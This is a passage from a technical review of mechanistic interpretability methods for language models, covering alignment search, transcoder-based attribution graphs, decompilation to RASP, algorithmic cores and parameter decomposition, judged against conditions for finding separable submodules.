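Alpaca's own errors limit how well any of these algorithms can predict its answers, so scores around 0.85 are about the highest to expect. Each variable in a successful alignment took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the activation space. The alignments also carried over to conditions not used in the search. Accuracy was 0.95 for a new price range, 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the question, and 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False".

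These transfer tests were important because the search alone could give misleading accuracy. When Wu and colleagues applied it to a LLaMA network with random weights, which could not do the task at all, accuracy still reached 0.69 in places, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. On the transfer tests, the random network's accuracy fell to zero.

The study is good evidence that Alpaca checks a price against each limit separately. It is much weaker evidence of how Alpaca compares two numbers, because the search finds where Alpaca stores the result of a comparison, not how it computes that result. The subspace that holds the result is more like a variable in a program than a function, so it fails Luczkow's first condition, which requires that it can be extracted and run on its own.

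Distributed alignment search has remained a standard tool. It located variables better than the other methods on the causal-variable track of the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used the same kind of learned subspace to argue that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the months, using ordinary base-10 addition.

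### How a successful swap can mislead

A swap can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Suppose that the activations for two inputs differ by an amount $d$ along a direction $u$, but later layers ignore $u$. Suppose also that later layers respond to another direction, $w$, at right angles to $u$, but the two inputs do not differ along it. Neither direction carries information from the input to the answer. Now let a search settle on the direction halfway between them, $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$. The swap adds

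$$\big(d\,u \cdot v\big)\, v = \tfrac{d}{2}\,(u + w)$$

to the base activation. The part along $w$ changes the answer, although neither run had that value there. The swap has used the difference along $u$ to switch on a dormant pathway. The same thing can happen with larger subspaces, including on the indirect-object task.

In this simple case, a researcher can detect the problem by removing the part of $v$ that later layers ignore. That leaves $w$, and a swap along $w$ changes nothing because the two runs have the same value along it. In a 2024 reply, several developers of distributed alignment search argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept, and that the reported cases came from how the experiments had trained and evaluated the subspaces. Neither side disputes that a swap can put a network into a state it would not reach by itself.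 *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) continues work on the problem by assigning activity that has no effect on behaviour to its own subspace.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a more general objection. Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows more complicated maps between activations and variables. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. Roughly, if the activations still determine the input, a powerful enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and write back whatever activations produce the required answer. With such maps, an algorithm for the indirect-object task matched language models with random weights with 100 per cent accuracy, even though those models could not perform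 the task.

Because a search that allows any map will find variables that are not there, the natural response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. When Wu and colleagues searched their random network with rotations, they found nothing that still held when the setting changed, so a restricted test can give a negative result. But the restriction assumes that models store variables linearly, which the test cannot confirm. If a model stores a variable in some other way, a search limited to rotations may miss it.

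Even simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several incompatible algorithms passed the same causal tests. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the relationship between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many.

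An explanation can arguably be useful without being unique, provided that it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Luczkow's terms fit this view fairly well, because they don't require researchers to rule out every other description. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for the count of ten, since two teams could divide the same model differently and both pass every test.

### Recovering whole programs

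All these tests start with a researcher's guess about the algorithm. It would be better to derive the algorithm from the weights, and the result could be written in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. "Select" determines which tokens each token attends to, "aggregate" combines information from the selected tokens, and elementwise operations transform each token separately, as an MLP layer does. Eberle and colleagues judged in 2025 that RASP helped people study what transformers could do in minimal settings but did not yet apply to real-world generative AI.

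Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into a dialect of RASP. They begin by giving a separate variable to every path that information about a token or its position can take through the attention heads. If the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, can be replaced with fixed linear ones, the resulting program reproduces the transformer exactly. The program is also extremely long, reaching 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers of four heads.

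The team then learns which lines it can remove or replace with constants, much as an automatic circuit search removes connections. Where possible, it replaces the remaining matrices with standard operations from a library, such as "select the token equal to this one". The translation succeeds if the program's predictions match the model's on at least 90 per cent of inputs. For the four-layer model, whose task was to find the most frequent character in a string, the program shrank from 16 million lines to three. For a one-layer model with the same task, it shrank from 56 lines to three. The two final programs are equivalent, as both count the characters and choose the most common.

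Luczkow's example was quicksort, but the program for sorting integers is closer to selection sort, which repeatedly picks out the next item. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the program starts with the smallest number. It then looks for numbers larger than the last one it wrote, favours the smallest of these, and writes that next. One of the program's steps matched nothing in the library, so the team worked out what it did from sample inputs.

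Success depended heavily on whether a model could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They used algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules (for example, all strings of correctly nested brackets).

| | Models handled longer inputs | Translation succeeded | Models did not handle longer inputs | Translation succeeded |
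|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the models that failed on longer inputs relied on heuristics that don't correspond to any short program. But the method can also miss a short program that exists, for instance when the linear normalisation is inaccurate, as happened with a model for brackets nested up to three deep.

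Because the translation begins with the weights, it is less vulnerable than a learned map to the charge of inventing the algorithm. The program also runs on its own and covers inputs of different lengths, which circuits usually don't. The main limitation is scale. The models had one, two or four layers, with widths such as 16, 64 and 256, and each had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data are too varied. They do think it plausible that one contains separate sub-programs for particular tasks, which is very nearly what Luczkow asks, but they have not tested this. (Forecasters also have a market on extracting a program from a model's weights.)

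### Deciding whether two networks share an algorithm

If a small model and a large one used the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both. Sun and Toneva propose a test for this that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how easily a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. If a model's own variants resemble it no more than the other model does, the two probably share an algorithm. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the models are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 when they are always distinguishable.

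The first test of the method used transformers whose algorithms were already known. They implemented six RASP algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 transformers for each algorithm. Transformers that shared an algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

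They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters, on the indirect-object task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. A result for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model might therefore hold for one with 2.8 billion. The comparison still depends on knowing each model's circuit well enough to avoid altering it, and similar activations are only indirect evidence of a shared procedure.

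### Algorithmic cores

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for what stays the same when different networks learn the same task. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of a model's activations at one point in the network. It is sufficient, meaning the model can still do the task when everything else is removed from the activations at that point, and necessary, meaning performance falls to about chance when only the core is removed.

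To find a core, Schiffman records the activations for many prompts in a matrix $H$, and the gradients of the answer with respect to those activations in a matrix $J$. He then uses a standard decomposition of the product,

$$HJ^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$$

to rank directions by how much they both vary between prompts and affect the answer. The dormant-pathway example would score zero here, because the direction that varies and the direction that matters are at right angles.

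Schiffman began with three one-layer transformers, each 64 dimensions wide, that had learned to predict a simple random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and their three-dimensional cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions. But the cores held the same information, and their rules for moving from one state to the next closely matched those of the process. In two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53, the cores contained rotations, which he recovered without proposing them in advance.

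The addition models also show how hard it is to count submodules. When training continued with a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Since a single rotation of the right kind is enough to do modular addition, the result could be counted as one adder or as one adder per rotation.

Schiffman then studied six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to a Qwen model (32 billion). In every model, he found a one-dimensional core for subject-verb agreement. His measure is the probability that a model favours a plural verb more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. With only the core left, the score was at least 0.91. Without the core it was at most 0.25, and with the core flipped it was at most 0.10. In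 one model, flipping the core after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied a similar intervention throughout longer passages, the models also made mistakes with verbs he had not used to find the core, such as "has".

The indirect-object task needed two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence, with a total of 16 to 143 dimensions depending on the model. Keeping only these cores at the two sites preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, and flipping either one made the models choose the wrong name. Removing both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts how the core at the end responds to a swap at the repeated name. A rule fitted to one model explained 60 per cent of the response in another on average, compared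 with 77 per cent for a rule fitted to that other model itself.

Flipping a core is close to the reversal test that Luczkow suggests, and several of these models are more capable than OPT-66B. The cores are therefore some of the best evidence that large models contain compact, controllable variables. They are much weaker evidence of submodules, because a core is "sufficient" only while the rest of the network keeps running. Earlier layers must still compute whether the subject is plural, and later ones must convert that into a verb. The method also requires a precise question about one behaviour at a time, and Schiffman acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control do not fully describe a mechanism.

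### What it would take to prove that no other submodules exist

A failed search would not prove that a model contains only one submodule, which is the alternative Luczkow gives to finding ten. Wu and colleagues say their method may miss an algorithm that a model uses, because the model may store a variable in a highly non-linear way or because researchers can test only the algorithms they think of. Few people would have thought to test the Fourier method of modular addition, for example.

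A proof would first need an exact definition of a submodule, including how small it must be, how accurately it must work alone and which maps researchers may use to find it. If the definition allows any map, the theorem about non-linear maps suggests that researchers will find nearly every algorithm somewhere in the model. If it allows only simple maps, the proof will cover only submodules that the model stores in a simple way. Researchers would then have to explain the model's behaviour on every kind of input, not just on prompts for one task, and show that no remaining part of the computation meets the definition. They would also need a formal definition of "understandable", since a procedure that nobody understands today might make sense later.

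The exact translation into RASP comes closest to a complete account because, before pruning, it leaves nothing out. But its length grows exponentially with the number of layers, since in each layer a path either goes through one of the attention heads or skips them all. OPT-66B has 64 layers of 72 heads, which makes $73^{64}$ paths, or about $10^{119}$. Huang and colleagues prune in stages to avoid writing out every line, but pruning keeps only what matters for the chosen task, and a proof of absence would have to cover everything else.

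## Replacing layers with sparse features and tracing their influence

Attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons all make poor units of analysis, so some researchers train a substitute for the neurons. The substitute has far more units, called features, but only a few are active at once. Researchers then trace how these features influence one another. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024 that almost certainly meets Luczkow's capability condition.

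### Learning sparse features

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, and converts it into a much longer vector of feature activations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU changes negative values to zero. A second matrix then rebuilds the original vector as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. In the basic version, training minimises

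$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second, the sparsity term, penalises each feature in proportion to its activation, which pushes most features to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Training does not specify what a feature should mean, so researchers label each one afterwards, mainly by reading the passages of text that activate it.

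A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so $\text{MLP}(x)$ replaces $x$ in the first term of the loss. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, explain that a sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point but doesn't cleanly show how features at one layer produce those at the next. The features pass through an MLP layer, where the effect of one feature depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces that layer, so a feature's direct effect on a later feature becomes a simple product of vectors. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. They dropped the sparsity term and kept only the 48 largest activations at each token.

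Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that Anthropic used on Haiku, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ is therefore

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

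where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a different sparsity term:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their activations. Multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's output vectors prevents training from reducing the penalty simply by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

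The cross-layer design removes repeated features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information it still needs. With a separate transcoder at each layer, every round of amplification appears as another feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer.

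The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The team also trained one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, then replaced that model's MLP layers with the features. On prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, the modified model chose the same next token half the time.

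### Building an attribution graph

Since the substitute gives a different answer so often, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for one prompt at a time. The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. They build it in six steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and add to each layer's reconstructed output whatever the transcoder missed. These corrections are the error terms.
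3. Freeze the attention proportions and the normalisation factors at the values they took in that run.
4. Compute the direct influence of every active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output.
6. Group features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes", by hand.

After step 3, the corrected model gives exactly the original output. This is automatic, so it is not evidence that the features explain anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction with a transcoder at each layer, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

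With everything else frozen, influence is linear. For a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$, it is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^\top J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the frozen network carries a signal from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads. The influences on a feature add up to its total input, which is then compared with a threshold to determine whether the feature is active. Error terms influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace them back. Papers such as *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) still use the formula.

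Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the influences and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled values, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, $A^3$ paths of three, and so on. The total influence along all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98 per cent of the influence within the remaining graph. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and 499 in 500 connections.

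In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital", each in different capitalizations and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. In the diagram, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each initial to features that promote "DAG".

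Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline and, as a control, compares each intervention on a labelled group with one on the same number of random features from the same layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a public library for building attribution graphs on open models.

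### Results on Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku, which completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path in the graph ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". Another ran straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to be both reasoning in two steps and using a memorised association.

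After fixing the labels and groups, the team tested this by intervening on the original model. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. They then inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the specific wrong answer expected from the graph. This is strong evidence for an intermediate step.

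In another experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the method usually fails to explain a single answer, it is some way from identifying a part that performs a task on every input.

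The interventions are also not a fully independent check on the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen during them, which nearly guarantees that inhibiting a feature will have the predicted effect on the features it influences directly. The interventions therefore mainly test whether the effect carries through to later features and to the output. The researchers usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. They suspect they had to do this because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

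More systematic tests found that the graphs predict nearby effects fairly well but are less reliable over long chains. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first feature. The team also made the same changes to the original model and to its corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

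### Completeness and replacement scores

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens rather than error terms, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence reaching the output that starts at input tokens rather than error terms.

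A high replacement score is harder to achieve than high completeness because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose an output lies four steps from the input, and at every step 90 per cent of the influence comes from the previous feature (or, at the start, the input token) and 10 per cent from an error term. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths, which helps explain their advantage. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder, against 0.78 and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer.

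Pruning lowers the scores because whatever it removes counts as error. For another acronym prompt, a graph that kept 95 per cent of the influence had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered its completeness to 0.70.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with an open-source library. They report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95, but don't give separate figures for the two models. Training the transcoder for Llama took 17 hours on eight high-end processors, so researchers outside the large companies can now do this work on small models. Of the two models, only Llama-3.2-1B might meet Luczkow's capability condition.

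The scores are higher than in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose with conversation length, though it did not establish why, so scores from different sets of prompts are not directly comparable.

A high score also doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. If researchers used the model's own neurons as the features, there would be no reconstruction error and both scores would be 1, but the graph would be as hard to read as the original network. Researchers compute the replacement score with attention frozen and with error terms that make the output match the original model's, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the substitute gets 80 per cent of answers right.

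### Why a feature group is not yet a submodule

Freezing attention can leave the most important step out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, presumably because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the letter B being copied from the right option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. This gap is serious for Luczkow's purposes because sorting and looking things up depend on selecting the right item.

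Ameisen and colleagues suggest a way to fill it. A head's queries and keys are both roughly sums of contributions from features, so their dot product splits into pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_s \sum_t a_s a_t\, (W_Q d_s) \cdot (W_K d_t)$$

Each term gives the effect of a pair of features, one at token $i$ and one at token $j$. But with 100 active features at each token, a single head would have 10,000 pairs, and the behaviour may be spread over several heads. They also propose learning sparse features for the attention layers themselves. Yang and colleagues use attention maps from the part of their model that processes images, but only to help people interpret features. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention and describe tracing it as an important next step.

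A graph also covers only one prompt, whereas a submodule for addition would have to add any pair of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore looked for connections that hold on every prompt. The direct weight between two features, ignoring attention, is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Because millions of features share the residual stream, many pairs have a large weight between them even though they are never active together. Multiplying each weight by $\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]/\mathbb{E}[a_t]$, which is larger when the two features tend to be active at the same time, reduced this interference, and many more of the connections then made sense. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero, so the correction hides connections that explain why something did not happen. Restricting the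 search to one narrow task worked better, and for two-digit addition most connections were interpretable.

Suppression also causes problems in graphs of single prompts, because these graphs show only active features and leave out suppressed ones. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To find the "can't answer" features, the researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

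Feature splitting makes it difficult to decide what counts as one part. As a transcoder grows, its features tend to become more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, leaving the general feature to cover something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A supernode can therefore contain different features on each prompt, and the number of parts researchers count may depend on the size of their dictionary. Features in smaller dictionaries are more general, but these dictionaries capture less of the model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which are designed to learn general and specific features together, as a possible solution.

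Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the substitute works the same way as the model. In the Copenhagen example, the features for the city activate a feature for Denmark, and the two reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder hides this exchange, so its design makes the graphs easier to read but may also make them less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues hope to train transcoders to match the model's mechanisms directly. Draye and colleagues tried the related idea of training for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

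Error terms can also account for most of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost every node over the scrambled words was an error term, and they could not identify what triggered the refusal. Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, though with diminishing returns.

The isolation condition still needs to be tested by running a group of features without the rest of the model. The published diagrams are not meant to pass such a test. They often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that indicate a prompt is about mathematics, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether the parts they highlight are sufficient. Lindsey and colleagues report that parallel mechanisms in Haiku sometimes operate fairly independently, most clearly when the model adds numbers. But they doubt that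 cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to describe a model, and some researchers now divide up the model's own weights instead of training a substitute.

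## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

A transcoder is built differently from the layer it replaces, so its features may not correspond to anything in the original model. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the model's own weights into pieces that sum to the originals. The pieces are chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Any subset of them adds up to a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

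Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, want the pieces to have four properties. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any given input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. Each piece should also be as simple as possible. Pieces with all four properties would be strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms, if large networks have such things. The method assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise there would be no separable parts to find.

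### From toy models to a language model

The method has gone through three main versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from January 2025, used gradients to estimate which pieces of the network mattered for a given input. Each piece was a full set of weights, so splitting a network into 100 pieces took as much memory as storing 100 copies of it. Stochastic parameter decomposition followed in June 2025. It used much smaller pieces, trained a separate network to predict which ones mattered, and tested those predictions by removing random amounts of the rest. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but the closest anyone came to using it on a whole language model was one layer of GPT-2 small. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, several of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which also searches for the removals that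 do the most damage. They applied it to every layer of a small language model.

### How adversarial decomposition works

The method splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one pieces, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Given an input vector $x$, a subcomponent computes the number $V_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of the vector $U_c$ to the matrix's output. It therefore responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms in superposition. The remainder, $\Delta$, is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ always add up to exactly the original matrix.

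A second neural network, the causal importance function, takes the model's activations as input and gives each subcomponent a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A score of 0 means the subcomponent should be removable at that token, wholly or partly, without affecting the model's final output, and a score of 1 means it has to stay. The remainder always scores 0.

To test the scores, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$, which can take any value from $g_c$ to 1:

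$$W'(m) = \sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3, for example, may run at anything from 30 per cent of its strength to full strength. The model with masked weights should give nearly the same output probabilities as the original, so training penalises the KL divergence between them:

$$D\big(f(x; W),\, f(x; W'(m))\big)$$

Checking every possible set of masks would take too many runs, so the method chooses masks in two ways, each supplying one term of the loss. For the stochastic term, $L_{stoch}$, it draws random masks $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,\xi_c$, with each $\xi_c$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the adversarial term, $L_{adv}$, it uses gradient ascent to search the permitted ranges for masks that maximize the divergence.

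Three more terms control what the subcomponents are like. Let $g_{x,c}$ be the importance of subcomponent $c$ at token $x$, in a batch of $N$ tokens. The first of these terms reduces the number of subcomponents that matter at each token:

$$L_{imp} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \sum_c g_{x,c}^{\,p}$$

where $p$ is a positive exponent. The next charges more for each use of a subcomponent that matters at many tokens:

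$$L_{freq} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \sum_c g_{x,c}^{\,p} \,\log_2\!\Big(1 + \sum_{x'} g_{x',c}^{\,p}\Big)$$

This frequency term is necessary because a single rank-one subcomponent can sometimes hold two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism matters at four tokens and another at four different tokens, each with an importance of 1. Without the factor of $1/N$, the first penalty is 8 whether the mechanisms share a subcomponent or have one each. The frequency penalty is $8 \log_2 9$, or about 25.4, if they share, and $8 \log_2 5$, or about 18.6, if they are separate. Even with this penalty, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents served two unrelated computations, depending on whether $V_c \cdot x$ was positive or negative.

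The last term, $L_\Delta$, penalises the squared size of the remainder. The full loss is

$$L = \beta_1 L_{adv} + \beta_2 L_{stoch} + \beta_3 L_{imp} + \beta_4 L_{freq} + \beta_5 L_\Delta$$

with each $\beta$ setting the weight of one term. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that these are the best terms to use, and they say that the field still lacks a principled measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

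### Why it must be possible to remove pieces in any combination

It would be easier to delete all the unimportant pieces at once and check whether the output stays the same, but Bushnaq and colleagues construct a deliberately useless decomposition that passes this test perfectly. For each text in the training data, it has a piece that gives the original model's output on that text when run alone. That piece has an importance of 1 for its own text and 0 for all others. One last piece, unimportant everywhere, makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The decomposition is only a lookup table, which anyone could build without looking inside the model, and it would fail on new text.

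It also fails when the test leaves some unimportant pieces in place, because pieces made for other texts then interfere with the output. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output, so the stricter rule counts both as important.

Unlike attribution graphs, a decomposition that passes the stricter test should let researchers combine explanations of different prompts. If one set of pieces explains the output on one prompt and a second set explains it on another, running both sets together should still give nearly the right output on each. Researchers could then extend their explanations from single prompts to a whole task, such as closing brackets, and in principle to the whole model. Luczkow's submodules would need something like this property, because a submodule that adds numbers must do so on every suitable prompt.

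However, a decomposition can be held to too strict a standard of robustness. An adversary can sometimes combine small amounts of random interference from many idle pieces into a large effect, so requiring robustness against such an adversary would rule out decompositions that most people would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest a practical standard, that a decomposition should survive the removals researchers are likely to make on the text they care about.

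### Results on a model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They split 24 of its weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of the subcomponents ended up in use. At any one token, an average of 205, or 2.1 per cent of those in use, had an importance above zero.

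The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on different selections of subcomponents, without the remainder. Cross-entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same error.

| What runs | Cross-entropy | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
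| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All subcomponents, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance raises cross-entropy by 0.23, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth. The decline looks much worse when measured in training compute, because the later stages of training bring only small gains. Few other researchers report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 that recovered 10 per cent of the training compute when it replaced a single layer, but the two models are so different that the comparison means little.

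Adversarially chosen removals do far more damage than random ones. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better search methods during training could make the decomposition considerably more robust. It is still unclear whether explanations of separate prompts can be combined as they hope.

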